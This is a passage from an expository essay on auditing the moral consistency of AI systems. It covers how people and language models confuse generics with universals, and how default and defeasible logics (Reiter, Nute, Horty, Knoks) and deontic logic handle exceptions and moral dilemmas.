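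Step 4 is therefore a prediction. Lerner and Leslie report no experiment in which people who accept exceptions to "Lying is wrong" say yes to "Lying is always wrong", although one would be easy to run. The prediction is plausible because "wrong" fits the description of a characteristic property well, but the 51% and 78% figures are not estimates for moral sentences.

Lerner and Leslie answer several objections. One is that people drop "All tigers have stripes" as soon as they see a stripeless tiger, whereas many stand by "Lying is always wrong" after hearing about the murderer at the door. They reply that a false universal can remain attractive after a counterexample, as it did for participants who took the quiz first. Similarly, the principle that every condition defines a set still seems right to mathematicians who know that it leads to paradox.

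The effect comes from the way the mind stores information about kinds, so it should extend to morality, even if morality is governed by rules or known by reflection rather than observation. A defender of the policy might reply that philosophers are trained in logic and have plenty of time, but the three-year-olds also understood "all" and still made the mistake. Extra time helps only people who spend it looking for counterexamples, and the philosophers in question let the principle override the counterexamples they find.

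A sharper objection is that premise 5 is itself a universal claim that sounds obviously right, which by the argument's own standard is no reason to believe it. Lerner and Leslie answer that they believe it because many particular cases support it and they know of none against it, not because of how it sounds. This seems a good answer, and it also indicates that the argument doesn't undermine universal rules that people defend with reasons. Kant, for example, considered the case of the murderer and still gave reasons for the duty of truthfulness. Someone who does that may be wrong about lying, but he isn't mistaking a generalization with exceptions for a universal one.

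### Twenty-eight models and the word "deductively"

Experiments can also test whether language models distinguish generics from universals. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models on 20 patterns of default (or defeasible) reasoning. The simplest pattern is inferring that Tweety flies because Tweety is a bird. They wrote 20 examples of each pattern and required yes-or-no answers. On the 15 least controversial patterns, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the expected answer at least 96% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo performed at about chance level, and one version of Code Llama, a programming model, scored 6%.

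For eight patterns they asked three matched questions:

- From "Birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird", can we *defeasibly infer* "Tweety flies"? (Yes.)
- From the same premises, does it *deductively follow* that Tweety flies? (No, because Tweety might be an exception.)
- From "*All* birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird", does it deductively follow? (Yes.)

A model that understands generics should accept "Tweety flies" as a default inference from "Birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird", but reject it as a deduction. If the premises add that Tweety doesn't fly, it should reject the default inference too. Kirkpatrick and Sterken report that the models were right about the default inferences 59–87% of the time, but rejected the same inferences as deductions only 25–61% of the time. The 87% comes from the pattern in which the premises say that Tweety doesn't fly. On that pattern the models also rejected the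 deduction 90% of the time, which is outside the reported range. On the other seven patterns, they accepted the default inference 59–81% of the time and rejected the deduction 25–61% of the time.

The table converts these scores into the share of yes answers for six of the eight patterns, with an example of each.

| Premises and conclusion | Default inference from the generic | Deduction from the generic | Deduction from "all" |
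|---|---|---|---|
| Birds fly; Tweety is a bird. So Tweety flies. | 81% | 75% | 75% |
| Birds fly; Tweety doesn't fly. So Tweety isn't a bird. | 80% | 66% | 69% |
| Birds fly; Tweety is a bird and a sparrow. So Tweety flies. | 76% | 69% | 68% |
| Birds fly; whales swim; Tweety is a bird. So Tweety flies. | 73% | 70% | 65% |
| Dogs have a tail; David and Chuck are dogs; Chuck has no tail. So David has a tail. | 59% | 39% | 30% |
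| Birds fly; Tweety is a bird; Tweety doesn't fly. So Tweety flies. | 13% | 10% | 7% |

In the first four rows, where the premises mention no exceptional bird or dog, adding "all" barely changed how often the models called the argument a deduction. The models may read "Birds fly" as "All birds fly", but a habit of saying yes would produce nearly the same numbers. A model that said yes three times out of four, regardless of the question, would score about 75% on the default inferences, 25% on the deductions from generics and 75% on the deductions from "all". The actual averages for the first row are 81%, 25% and 75%. Kirkpatrick and Sterken themselves suggest that some models may be defaulting to yes.

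The differences between models also suggest that some lean towards yes and others towards no. On all eight patterns, the models that did better on the deductions from generics tended to do worse on those from "all", although for one pattern the correlation was too weak to be significant. Misreading generics doesn't predict this, because a model that misreads them should do badly only on the deductions from generics, and a model that understands both should do well on both.

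The habit can't be the whole explanation, because the models clearly took notice of the premises. Once they read that Tweety doesn't fly, they almost stopped saying yes. (By the rules of classical logic yes is still correct in the bottom right cell, since anything follows from contradictory premises, but one can hardly blame a model for balking.)

Better evidence of misreading comes from the explanations that some models wrote when Kirkpatrick and Sterken asked them to reason step by step. GPT-4 wrote that "Snerfs are happy" implies that all snerfs are happy, whatever their other characteristics. It then gave the right answer, so its yes-or-no score wouldn't have revealed the mistake. Gemini 1.5 Flash was told that hummingbirds drink nectar and that a hummingbird called Frank doesn't, and it wrote that Frank *contradicts* the general statement. The spurious contradiction between A1 and A3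 has the same form, with Ana's lie to the attacker in place of Frank.

None of the sentences in the study were moral, and its newest models date from 2024. Kirkpatrick and Sterken list OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 among the models still to test, so the study's percentages are weak evidence about the systems people use in 2026. Default reasoning did improve with general ability, as scores correlated at 0.72 with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from different models. But on seven of the eight patterns, the models that were better at accepting default inferences were worse at rejecting them as deductions, so progress on one needn't bring progress on the other. Reasoning at length does not reliably help either. Among models that scored above 75%, step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy by 11 points on average, although it raised the accuracy of one version of GPT-4o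 by 17 points.

Two related studies that Kirkpatrick and Sterken cite don't settle the question either. Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2024) found that models' reasoning with generics is partly non-monotonic, and Allaway and McKeown (2025) tested 12 models on five rules of default reasoning.

### How the mistake can enter an audit

A system that answers yes to "Is lying always wrong?" may be answering the generic question, as the four-year-olds did. Taken literally, the yes seems to support line 1 of the nine-line derivation, and it contradicts A3 if the system also asserts A3. Kirkpatrick and Sterken didn't test models for this mistake, but it is a reasonable worry because models learn from text by people who make it.

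A tendency to say yes can produce the same result without any confusion about generics. Suppose a system says yes to three quarters of all questions, whatever they are about. It will say yes to both "Is lying always wrong?" and "Is it acceptable to lie to an attacker?" more than half the time ($0.75 \times 0.75 \approx 0.56$). The auditor has found a real contradiction, but it reflects how the system responds to yes-or-no questions and provides very little evidence about its view of lying.

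The model that translates the answers can make the opposite mistake. If it treats "Lying is wrong" the way GPT-4 treated "Snerfs are happy", it will write $\forall x\,(L(x) \rightarrow W(x))$ for a speaker who allowed exceptions. The results for Gemini 1.5 are a reason to check whether the Gemini-based translators in Nokhiz and colleagues' audit made this mistake, though they don't show that it happened.

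A human reviewer may not catch this mistake. In English, the formula reads "Every lie is wrong". If Lerner and Leslie are right, that will sound true to many people who believe only that lying is wrong, so a reviewer who asks whether the formula sounds right could approve it. Asking whether the speaker would apply it to Ana's lie brings a counterexample to mind. In the experiments on ducks and lions, thinking of counterexamples reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

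## How do default and defeasible logics keep a rule together with its exceptions?

An auditor who knows that a speaker allows exceptions to A1 ("Lying is wrong") still has to write A1 in a form the checker can use. In classical logic, the auditor can write a universal formula, which is too strong, or add a list of exceptions to it, but hardly any speaker has a complete list. Since the late 1970s, computer scientists and philosophers have developed logics that treat such a generalization as a rule of inference that applies only under certain conditions. The rule can fail to apply to Ana's lie without being false, so the auditor can add A3 ("It is not wrong to lie to an attacker about where his victim is hiding") without producing a contradiction.

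### The parts of a default rule

Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, proposed one of the most popular of these logics. He was a computer scientist interested in reasoning about a world that the reasoner knows only in part, and he regarded conclusions reached by default as beliefs that later observations may overturn. A default rule has three parts:

$$\frac{\text{prerequisite} : \text{justification}}{\text{conclusion}}$$

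A default rule lets us believe its conclusion if we believe its prerequisite and our beliefs are consistent with its justification. TU Dresden's *Introduction to Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, a set of lecture slides, illustrates this with the presumption of innocence. If someone is accused, and nothing we believe rules out their innocence, we may conclude that they are innocent. We don't need evidence for the justification as long as nothing we believe contradicts it.

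With $L(x)$ for "x is a lie" and $W(x)$ for "x is wrong", A1 becomes the *lying default*:

$$\frac{L(x) : W(x)}{W(x)}$$

If x is a lie, and the claim that x is wrong is consistent with everything else we believe, we may conclude that x is wrong. Because x is a variable, this stands for a separate rule about each act. Reiter called a default *normal* when its justification, the formula checked for consistency, is the same as its conclusion, as it is here.

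Some generalizations with exceptions don't support a default. Reiter and Criscuolo (1980), in *Some Representational Issues in Default Reasoning*, contrast "Most voters prefer Carter" with "Most birds fly". We would assume that Polly flies if told only that she is a bird, but we wouldn't assume that Maureen prefers Carter if told only that she is a voter. They reserve defaults for statements about what is typical of a kind. The lying default therefore fairly translates A1 only if the speaker means A1 to create a presumption against each lie, as most speakers probably do.

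### Extensions, and why A3 causes no contradiction

A default theory consists of a set $D$ of defaults and a set $K$ of ordinary formulas that we take as known. (Reiter writes $W$ for $K$, but $W$ already means "wrong" here.) What follows from the theory is an *extension*, a set of conclusions that someone reaches by applying as many defaults as can be applied together. Yuasa and Arikawa (1990), in *Pseudo Extension and Belief Revision in Default Reasoning*, restate Reiter's way of testing whether a set $E$ is an extension. Let $\mathrm{Th}(X)$ be everything that follows classically from $X$, and build up a sequence of sets:

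$$E_0 = K, \qquad E_{i+1} = \mathrm{Th}(E_i) \cup \Bigl\{\gamma \;:\; \tfrac{\alpha\,:\,\beta}{\gamma} \in D,\ E_i \vdash \alpha,\ E \nvdash \neg\beta\Bigr\}$$

At each stage we draw all the classical consequences of what we have and add the conclusion $\gamma$ of any default whose prerequisite $\alpha$ we have already derived and whose justification $\beta$ is consistent with $E$. If the union of $E_0, E_1, E_2, \dots$ is $E$, then $E$ is an extension.

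The definition looks circular because the construction that tests $E$ uses $E$ itself. Reiter defined it this way because a default may cause no conflict at an early stage but clash with something we derive later, so we have to check its justification against the finished set. In practice we guess a candidate and see whether the construction returns it. Yuasa and Arikawa point out that the test can confirm an extension but gives no method for finding one.

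For Ana's lie $c$, let $K$ contain lines 2 to 4 of the nine-line derivation:

- $\forall x\,(H(x) \rightarrow \neg W(x))$, which is A3
- $H(c)$, the facts of Ana's case
- $L(c)$, since a lie to an attacker is a lie

The lying default replaces line 1. The candidate extension is $E = \mathrm{Th}(K)$, the ordinary consequences of the three formulas in $K$. The default's prerequisite, $L(c)$, holds. But $\neg W(c)$ follows from A3 and the facts, so the justification $W(c)$ is inconsistent with $E$ and the default adds nothing. The construction returns $\mathrm{Th}(K)$, which is therefore an extension. It is consistent and contains $\neg W(c)$ but not $W(c)$.

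Suppose we had guessed that the set also contains $W(c)$. It would then contain both $W(c)$ and $\neg W(c)$, and therefore every sentence. The justification still fails, so the construction again returns only $\mathrm{Th}(K)$. Because this differs from the guess, the contradictory set is not an extension.

The lying default can still apply to other lies. Suppose we add $L(b)$ to $K$, where $b$ is the car dealer's lie about the brakes. Nothing in $K$ implies that this lie is not wrong, so the default applies and the extension includes $W(b)$.

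Without A3 in $K$, nothing blocks the lying default from applying to Ana's lie too, so the extension contains $W(c)$. Restoring A3 removes $W(c)$. A speaker who explains A1 after the event can therefore change the result, which no clarification could do in the classical derivation. If the speaker agrees with Kant, the auditor can add $\forall x\,(L(x) \rightarrow W(x))$ to $K$ alongside A3, and the contradiction correctly returns.

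### Two defaults that disagree

So far A3 has been a strict formula. A speaker might instead give the exception as a generalization with exceptions of its own: "Lies that save a life are not wrong." (A lie might save one life and cost two.) Let $S(x)$ mean "x is a lie that saves a life". The *rescue default* is then

$$\frac{S(x) : \neg W(x)}{\neg W(x)}$$

Let $K$ contain only $L(c)$ and $S(c)$. Applying the lying default adds $W(c)$, which contradicts the rescue default's justification and so blocks that default. Applying the rescue default instead adds $\neg W(c)$, which blocks the lying default. Both results pass Reiter's test, so the theory has two extensions, one in which Ana's lie is wrong and one in which it isn't.

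Neither extension contains a contradiction. But *Representation Theory for Default Logic* cites Reiter's proof that any two extensions of a normal theory contradict each other, so an auditor who pooled their contents would always find a contradiction. An auditor could easily pool them when listing "conclusions the system is committed to".

A speaker who went to the trouble of mentioning lies that save a life didn't mean to leave Ana's case open. Reiter and Criscuolo discuss an example of the same form. All Québécois are Canadians, Canadians typically speak English as their native language, and Québécois typically don't. Two extensions result for a person from Quebec, and only one is reasonable. Their repair is to name the exception in the justification of the broader default. For A1 this gives

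$$\frac{L(x) : W(x) \wedge \neg S(x)}{W(x)}$$

$K$ contains $S(c)$, so the justification is inconsistent with what we know about Ana's lie. Only the rescue default applies, and the single remaining extension contains $\neg W(c)$.

With $\neg S(x)$ in the justification, the auditor can conclude that the dealer's lie was wrong as long as nobody has reason to think it saved a life. If the prerequisite were $L(x) \wedge \neg S(x)$ instead, somebody would first have to establish that the lie saved no life. The universal formula with listed exceptions has the same problem, because the auditor can't use it to reach a verdict on a lie until every listed exception has been ruled out. The repair still brings back part of the old difficulty, because the auditor must know which exceptions to name.

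Reiter and Criscuolo offer an alternative for cases where the exception is untypical of the broader kind. Lies don't typically save lives, so the auditor can add a default that concludes $\neg S(x)$ from $L(x)$ when this is consistent, and a second that concludes $W(x)$ from $L(x) \wedge \neg S(x)$. Both defaults apply to the dealer's lie, so the auditor concludes that it was wrong. The first doesn't apply to Ana's lie, because we know that it saved a life, so the second doesn't apply either. All the rules in this version are normal, so the extra default is worth writing because Reiter's results about normal theories apply.

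### When an extension exists, and when it is inconsistent

Yuasa and Arikawa list the relevant results, which hold for *closed* theories, those whose defaults contain no free variables. (An auditor gets a closed theory by writing out each default for each named act.)

- Every normal theory has at least one extension.
- A theory has an inconsistent extension if and only if $K$ is inconsistent, and it then has no other extension.

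A theory whose defaults are not all normal may have no extension. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an abstract example, which we can fill in with a promise by Ana to keep quiet. The promise default lets us conclude that she keeps quiet, provided it is consistent to suppose that she does and that nobody gets hurt. If she keeps quiet, a second default lets us conclude that somebody gets hurt, provided this is consistent. If a candidate set leaves out her silence, the promise default adds it. If the set includes her silence, the second default adds that somebody gets hurt, and the promise default no longer applies. No candidate set is therefore an extension. The repaired lying default is not normal either, but it does not cause this problem in Ana's case.

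The result about inconsistent extensions is the most useful one for an audit, because it means that a contradiction in Reiter's logic can come only from $K$. If the auditor enters general principles as defaults and verdicts on cases as known formulas, the checker will report an inconsistency only when the verdicts contradict each other or the background premises. A1 alone therefore can't produce a false contradiction in Ana's case.

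Reiter and Criscuolo had already identified this kind of mistake in another field. Researchers stored general knowledge in diagrams called semantic networks, often without marking which statements allowed exceptions, so the diagrams looked inconsistent. Some researchers concluded that machines must learn to reason from inconsistent information. Reiter and Criscuolo replied that these researchers were, in part, "confusing default rules with first order facts about a world".

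Someone who asserts both "Lying is wrong" and "Lying is not wrong" as generalizations seems to have contradicted himself. But as defaults, the two claims have the same prerequisite and opposite conclusions, and Reiter's logic returns two consistent extensions, just as it does for the lying and rescue defaults. Consistent extensions don't show that the rules themselves are consistent, so an auditor needs a separate test for that.

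### Nute's defeasible logic

The philosopher Donald Nute took another approach. Instead of building complete sets of beliefs, his defeasible logic settles one conclusion at a time by comparing the rules for it with the rules against it. *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity* lists the ingredients:

- *Facts* are indisputable statements, such as "Ana told a lie."
- *Strict rules*, written with $\rightarrow$, have no exceptions. "Whatever is a lie to an attacker is a lie" is one.
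- *Defeasible rules*, written with $\Rightarrow$, support a conclusion that other rules can defeat.
- *Defeaters*, written with $\leadsto$, can block a conclusion but never support one.
- A *superiority relation*, written with $>$, ranks some rules above others.

Since "defeater" also has the broader meaning of any information that blocks a default conclusion, the rules with $\leadsto$ are better called *defeater rules*.

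In the usual version of the logic, anything that the facts and strict rules prove is settled. Any other conclusion $q$ has a defeasible proof if it meets three requirements. First, a strict or defeasible rule must support $q$, and that rule's conditions must already be proved. Second, the facts and strict rules must not prove $\neg q$. Third, every rule for $\neg q$ must either fail to apply or be outranked by a rule for $q$ that does apply.

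A1 and the exception for lies that save a life become

$$r_1:\ L(x) \Rightarrow W(x) \qquad\qquad r_2:\ S(x) \Rightarrow \neg W(x)$$

The facts are $L(c)$ and $S(c)$ for Ana's lie, and $L(b)$ for the car dealer's. Both rules apply to $c$, but only $r_1$ applies to $b$.

| Conclusion | No priority between the rules | $r_2 > r_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $W(c)$: Ana's lie is wrong | No proof, because $r_2$ opposes it undefeated | No proof, because $r_2$ opposes it undefeated |
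| $\neg W(c)$: Ana's lie is not wrong | No proof, because $r_1$ opposes it undefeated | Proof by $r_2$, which defeats $r_1$ |
| $W(b)$: the dealer's lie is wrong | Proof by $r_1$, which nothing opposes | Proof by $r_1$, which nothing opposes |

Without a priority, Reiter's logic gives two complete but opposite answers about Ana's lie, and Nute's gives none. Adding the priority lets us derive $\neg W(c)$ without rewriting $r_1$ to mention the exception.

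Defeasible rules can't produce a contradiction here if there are finitely many of them and their ranking contains no circles. Suppose they supported both $W(c)$ and $\neg W(c)$. Each applicable rule for $W(c)$ would have to be overridden by a higher-ranked rule for $\neg W(c)$, which would have to be overridden by a still higher-ranked rule for $W(c)$, and so on without end, which is impossible in a finite ranking. Both sentences can be proved only if both follow from the facts and strict rules alone, so, as in default logic, the auditor needs to look there for the source of any reported contradiction.

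### Rebutting and undercutting

The rescue rule opposes the lying rule by supporting the opposite verdict. The philosopher John Pollock called this a *rebutting* defeater, and distinguished it from an *undercutting* defeater, which attacks the connection between a reason and its conclusion. Suppose a wall looks red. If the painter tells you it is white, you have a rebutting defeater, because you have a reason to believe that it isn't red. If you learn that a red lamp lights the room, you have an undercutting defeater. You have no reason to think the wall is some other colour, and it may well be red, but its looking red is now only weak evidence that it is.

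The distinction between rebutting and undercutting a presumption matches the one between outweighed and cancelled duties. Ana's lie saved a life, which is a reason in favour of the lie and so rebuts the presumption that it was wrong. On Väyrynen's account, the fact that a lie was a move in the game Diplomacy undercuts the presumption, because it removes the usual reason against lying without being a reason in favour.

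An undercutting defeater stops a rule from applying without supporting the opposite conclusion. A normal default can't represent this, since only the opposite conclusion can block it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states that default logic in general fails to represent undercutting defeaters, but that seems too strong, because a default's justification can include exceptions. Let $W(x)$ mean "x is wrong" and $G(x)$ mean "x is a move in a game of Diplomacy". A lying default with the justification $W(x) \wedge \neg G(x)$ doesn't apply to lies in the game, and its failure to apply doesn't imply anything about whether those lies are wrong. We do have to rewrite the rule to add the exception, because default logic has no other way to undercut it.

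Nute's defeater rules come closer. The rule

$$r_3:\ G(x) \leadsto \neg W(x)$$

blocks the conclusion that a Diplomacy lie is wrong but can't be used to prove that it isn't. Yet $r_3$ is still not quite an undercutting defeater, because it opposes every argument for $W(x)$ and not just the one from lying. Imagine that a player tells a lie in order to humiliate a child at the table. A separate rule against humiliating children supports the verdict that this was wrong, and the rules of Diplomacy do nothing to weaken that reason. Unless the auditor ranks the rule against humiliation above $r_3$, however, $r_3$ blocks this verdict as well. An auditor who used $r_3$ carelessly could then miss a real conflict between the system's principles and its verdict on the case.

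### Horty's defaults as reasons

In Reiter's logic, a blocked default adds nothing to the extension. This is awkward if A1 is a principle of Ross's kind, since an outweighed duty is still supposed to carry moral weight. In the philosopher John Horty's theory, defaults have priorities and represent reasons. If a default's premise holds, it gives a reason for the conclusion, and that reason remains even when a stronger one defeats it.

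On this account, the fact that Ana would be lying is a reason against her act, and the fact that the lie will save a life is a stronger reason for it. If a system approves of her lie but still calls it regrettable, the auditor can record the regret as a defeated reason instead of writing $W(c)$.

Horty also allows defaults about the priorities themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this lets him treat undercutting defeaters as defaults that lower another default's weight below the threshold for providing a reason. A rule about Diplomacy could undercut the default against lying in this way without affecting the rule against humiliating children.

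Defaults with adjustable weights can therefore play a part in moral reasoning even if Dancy is right about the holism of reasons. According to the Encyclopedia, Valaris has objected that the formal treatment overlooks the deeper significance of particularism.

### Knoks's three models

Knoks uses a simplified form of Horty's theory to compare contributory and hedged principles. Let $a$ be "someone asks Ana a question", $v$ be "only a lie will protect the victim" and $q$ be "Ana lies".

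In the *contributory model*, a rule counts in favour of its conclusion, and a ranking gives the rules their weights. A truthfulness rule leads from $a$ to $\neg q$, and a protection rule leads from $v$ to $q$. Knoks calls a rule *triggered* if its premise follows from the facts, and *outweighed* if another triggered rule conflicts with it and is at least as strong. The triggered rules that aren't outweighed determine what Ana ought to do. If the protection rule is stronger, she ought to lie. If the two rules are equally strong, both are outweighed and she has no overall duty either way. A3 is consistent with both results, since it is only the claim that her lie isn't wrong.

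Rules can also conflict in larger groups. Suppose Ana has one reason to dine with Ben, another to dine with Carla and a third not to dine with both. She can act on any two of these reasons, but not all three. Knoks therefore counts two rules as conflicting if they both belong to a set of rules whose conclusions are jointly inconsistent but would be consistent if any one rule were removed.

In the *hedged model*, the rules yield overall obligations directly, but each may have an "unless" clause. The truthfulness rule becomes "If someone asks Ana a question, she ought not to lie, unless only a lie will protect the victim." Here only a lie will protect the victim, so the truthfulness rule yields no obligation, and Ana's obligation comes from the protection rule.

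The *mixed model* has both weights and hedges. Knoks motivates it with an example in which someone forces you to promise to have dinner with them. The contributory model can explain why you needn't go only by finding a weightier reason not to, which still leaves the promise as some reason to go. Intuitively, it is no reason at all. In the mixed model, the threat appears in the promise rule's hedge and undercuts the rule, so the rule gives you no reason to go. Constant's view of truthfulness fits this pattern. If someone asks you a question, that is a reason not to lie in reply, unless the person has no right to the truth.

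| Model | Truthfulness rule | Is there still a reason against Ana's lie? |
|---|---|---|
| Contributory | A question counts against lying in reply. | Yes, but the protection rule outweighs it. |
| Hedged | Ana ought not to lie in reply, unless only a lie will protect the victim. | Yes, but the need to protect the victim defeats it. |
| Mixed, following Constant | A question counts against lying in reply, unless the person asking has no right to the truth. | No, if the attacker has no such right. |

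Knoks proves that every contributory theory has an equivalent hedged theory, which is built by adding to each rule's hedge the premise of every conflicting rule that is at least as strong. If protection outweighs truthfulness, the contributory truthfulness rule gains the clause "unless only a lie will protect the victim" and becomes the hedged rule in the table. The two theories then agree about what is a reason for what, which reasons defeat which, and what Ana ought to do. Hedged theories can be translated back into contributory ones if their hedges mention only the premises of conflicting rules. A similar result connects hedged and mixed theories, except for mixed theories in which a rule's hedge mentions the premise of a conflicting rule.

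Knoks warns that the models are very simple, so the result may not carry over to everything philosophers have meant by these views. Even so, an auditor may not need to find out whether a speaker thinks of principles as weights or as rules with hedges. The auditor does need to know whether the speaker thinks an exception outweighs the usual reason or removes it, because the translations preserve that difference.

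None of the three models can yield inconsistent obligations unless a single rule demands something impossible. In the contributory model, if two conflicting rules both survived, one would be at least as strong as the other, so the other would be outweighed and would not survive. This proof assumes that the ranking compares any two conflicting rules, an assumption Knoks calls No Dilemmas. Knoks adopts it to study how principles resolve conflicts, but an auditor can't rely on it when checking whether a system has unresolvable conflicts between duties.

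### Where the priorities come from

Each of these logics can give the verdict in A3, but someone has to make the rescue rule take precedence, because the logic itself doesn't determine that saving a life matters more than telling the truth. Nute's logic needs $r_2 > r_1$, Reiter's needs the exception in the justification, and Knoks's models need a ranking or a hedge.

One proposal is *specificity*, the principle that a rule about a narrower kind defeats a conflicting rule about a broader kind. It gives the right result for "Lies that save a life are not wrong", since every such lie is a lie, and it explains why listeners naturally hear that sentence as an exception to A1. Some logics build the principle in, but Pollock rejected it except for a class of statistical inferences. Law gives a reason for caution, since a general constitutional guarantee of free speech can defeat a town's ban on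 a certain kind of sign. Specificity also can't rank A1 against A2 ("You should protect people from serious harm"), because not every lie protects someone and not every act of protection is a lie.

A fixed ranking of duties doesn't work either because, as Knoks points out, helping someone in need can outweigh one promise but be outweighed by another. Horty's defaults about priorities can represent the considerations that determine which duty takes priority in each case, but the auditor then also needs to know the priorities among those defaults.

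The auditor could ask the system which consideration matters more, and why, before asking about the case. An auditor who instead infers the ranking from the verdict would rank protection above truthfulness if the system approves of Ana's lie, and truthfulness above protection if it condemns the lie. Either verdict would then fit the system's principles, so the audit would test nothing.

### Bold and cautious conclusions

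When the rules leave a case unresolved, there are two ways to decide what to conclude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that logicians usually interpret default logic *credulously*, which means a reasoner may choose any one extension and believe everything in it. A *sceptical* reasoner accepts only what every extension contains. With the original lying and rescue defaults, a credulous reasoner may believe that Ana's lie is wrong, or that it isn't, while a sceptical one reaches no verdict. Nute's logic also yields no verdict when neither rule has priority over the other.

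Caution is sometimes clearly right, as in Reiter and Criscuolo's example of John, who is both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are typically pacifists and Republicans typically aren't, so we shouldn't assume anything about John's attitude to war.

A bold auditor can report false inconsistencies. Suppose the auditor picks the extension in which Ana's lie is wrong, reports this as what the system's principles imply, and then finds that the system calls the lie permissible. The apparent mismatch depends on the auditor's choice of extension. A sceptical auditor avoids this mistake but has fewer conclusions to compare with the system's verdicts, and so may miss some real mismatches.

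Even on a sceptical reading, we can attribute to a speaker conclusions the speaker would reject, because default logic doesn't allow reasoning by cases. Suppose Smith is either Amish or a Quaker, and both are normally pacifists. Reiter's logic doesn't let us conclude that Smith is a pacifist, because we don't know which group he belongs to and so can't establish the prerequisite of either default. Now suppose a speaker makes exceptions for lies that protect a child and for lies that protect a patient, and we know only that a certain lie protected one or the other. If we write each of the speaker's statements as a normal default, neither exception applies, but the default against lying does. The only extension then includes the conclusion that the lie was wrong, although the speaker would excuse it in either case.

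### Computational cost

To apply a default, a checker has to establish that the default's justification is consistent with the rest of the extension. In full first-order logic, a program can show that a set of formulas is inconsistent by finding a contradiction, but no program can confirm consistency in every case where it holds. Yuasa and Arikawa acknowledge that their constructive version of default logic has the same problem. An audit about a limited number of named people and acts can avoid it by replacing each general rule with its instances for those people and acts. The checker will then always finish, though the work can grow very quickly with the number of rules.

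Defeasible logic takes much less computation than default logic. *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity* presents an algorithm for theories without variables whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the theory. This is possible because the logic compares rules for a sentence with rules for its negation and never tests a whole set of beliefs for consistency. But the auditor has to do more preparation. "Ana stays with the child" and "Ana meets her friend at the station" are not negations of each other, so rules supporting them don't compete until the auditor adds strict rules stating that she can't do both.

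## When do conflicting duties or defaults amount to a real contradiction?

When two rules conflict, a priority between them settles what to do, but some conflicts may have no such priority. Suppose a doctor has two patients in equal need and time to save only one. An AI system may answer that she ought to save the first patient, answer separately that she ought to save the second, and agree that she can't save both. None of these answers is the negation of another, so an auditor who wants to show a contradiction needs extra premises.

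Greenspan (1983) uses the example of the doctor to explain the philosopher Ruth Marcus's claim that such dilemmas are real. Marcus meant that the doctor ought to save each patient but cannot save both, not that the doctor is unsure which one to save.

### From two duties to a contradiction

Let $A$ be "the doctor saves the first patient" and $B$ be "the doctor saves the second". $O$ again means "it is obligatory that", and $\Diamond$ means "it is possible that". *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics* (McConnell 1978) sets out the derivation in seven lines.

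| Line | Formula | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $O A$ | the system's answer about the first patient |
| 2 | $O B$ | the system's answer about the second patient |
| 3 | $\neg\Diamond(A \wedge B)$ | the facts: she can't save both |
| 4 | $O(A \wedge B) \rightarrow \Diamond(A \wedge B)$ | "ought" implies "can" |
| 5 | $(O A \wedge O B) \rightarrow O(A \wedge B)$ | the rule that joins duties |
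| 6 | $O(A \wedge B)$ | lines 1, 2 and 5 |
| 7 | $\neg O(A \wedge B)$ | lines 3 and 4 |

The system accepted lines 1 to 3, and the auditor added lines 4 and 5. Line 4 applies the principle that nobody has a duty to do what they can't do. Line 5 applies what philosophers call agglomeration, the rule that if you ought to do each of two things, you ought to do both. McConnell gives two reasons to believe this rule. It seems natural, and duty resembles necessity, for which the parallel rule clearly holds: if $A$ must be true and $B$ must be true, then "$A$ and $B$" must be true.

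There are three ways out, and each gives up something plausible.

- *No genuine dilemmas.* Lines 1 to 3 can't all be true. One duty may override the other, or the doctor's only real duty may be to save one of the two.
- *"Ought" without "can".* Line 4 is false. The doctor ought to save both, and she will fail in a duty whatever she does.
- *No agglomeration.* Line 5 is false. The doctor ought to save each patient but has no duty to save both.

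An auditor who drops line 4 or line 5 may still get a contradiction. McConnell points out that standard deontic logic excludes dilemmas in a second way. In that logic, if you ought to do something, you also ought to do whatever it necessarily involves. Saving the second patient involves not saving the first, so $O B$ gives $O \neg A$. But the logic also has a law against conflicting obligations, $O A \rightarrow \neg O \neg A$, so $O A$ gives $\neg O \neg A$, which contradicts $O \neg A$.

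Dropping that law also has a drawback, because it means rejecting one of the two simpler principles that imply it. These are that whatever is obligatory is permitted, and that "permitted" means "not forbidden". Someone who accepts the doctor's dilemma but keeps the usual definition of "permitted" must conclude that saving the first patient is obligatory and not permitted.

### Does anyone ever face a genuine dilemma?

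According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, Kant, Mill and Ross all assumed that an adequate moral theory does not allow genuine dilemmas, and philosophers began to challenge this assumption only in the last sixty years or so. McConnell defends the assumption against three arguments.

Some cases look like dilemmas. Sartre described a student who believed he ought to join the French forces fighting Germany and also that he ought to stay with his mother, who desperately needed him. In Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*, the devout Isabella can save her brother from execution only by sleeping with the man who condemned him. McConnell replies that even if we don't know what these people should do, there may still be an answer. Similarly, historians with evidence for two incompatible hypotheses don't conclude that neither is correct.

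Another argument is that people have many roles, such as friend, citizen, employee and spouse, and the duties of these roles are bound to conflict. McConnell agrees, but a conflict isn't a dilemma if one duty overrides the other, as helping an accident victim overrides keeping a lunch appointment.

The third argument is that people who have made such a choice often regret it, and would have regretted the other choice too, which suggests that either choice violates a duty. McConnell answers that regret is appropriate whenever something good is lost, even if you did what you should have done. Remorse would be better evidence, because it is appropriate only if you did wrong. But insisting that the doctor should feel remorse assumes that she did wrong, which is the point in dispute.

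These replies show only that dilemmas haven't been proved to exist, not that they don't exist. McConnell concedes that defenders of dilemmas could still say that appearances support their view.

Some hard choices aren't dilemmas on anyone's view. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) gives the example of choosing among equally needy people when none of them has a particular claim on your help. If you can't help them all, you don't wrong the ones you leave out. A system that recommends funding either of two needy groups may therefore be describing two good options, and in that case an auditor who writes $O A$ and $O B$ has recorded a dilemma that doesn't exist. The doctor's case is different if each patient has a claim on her care.

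### When duties can be joined

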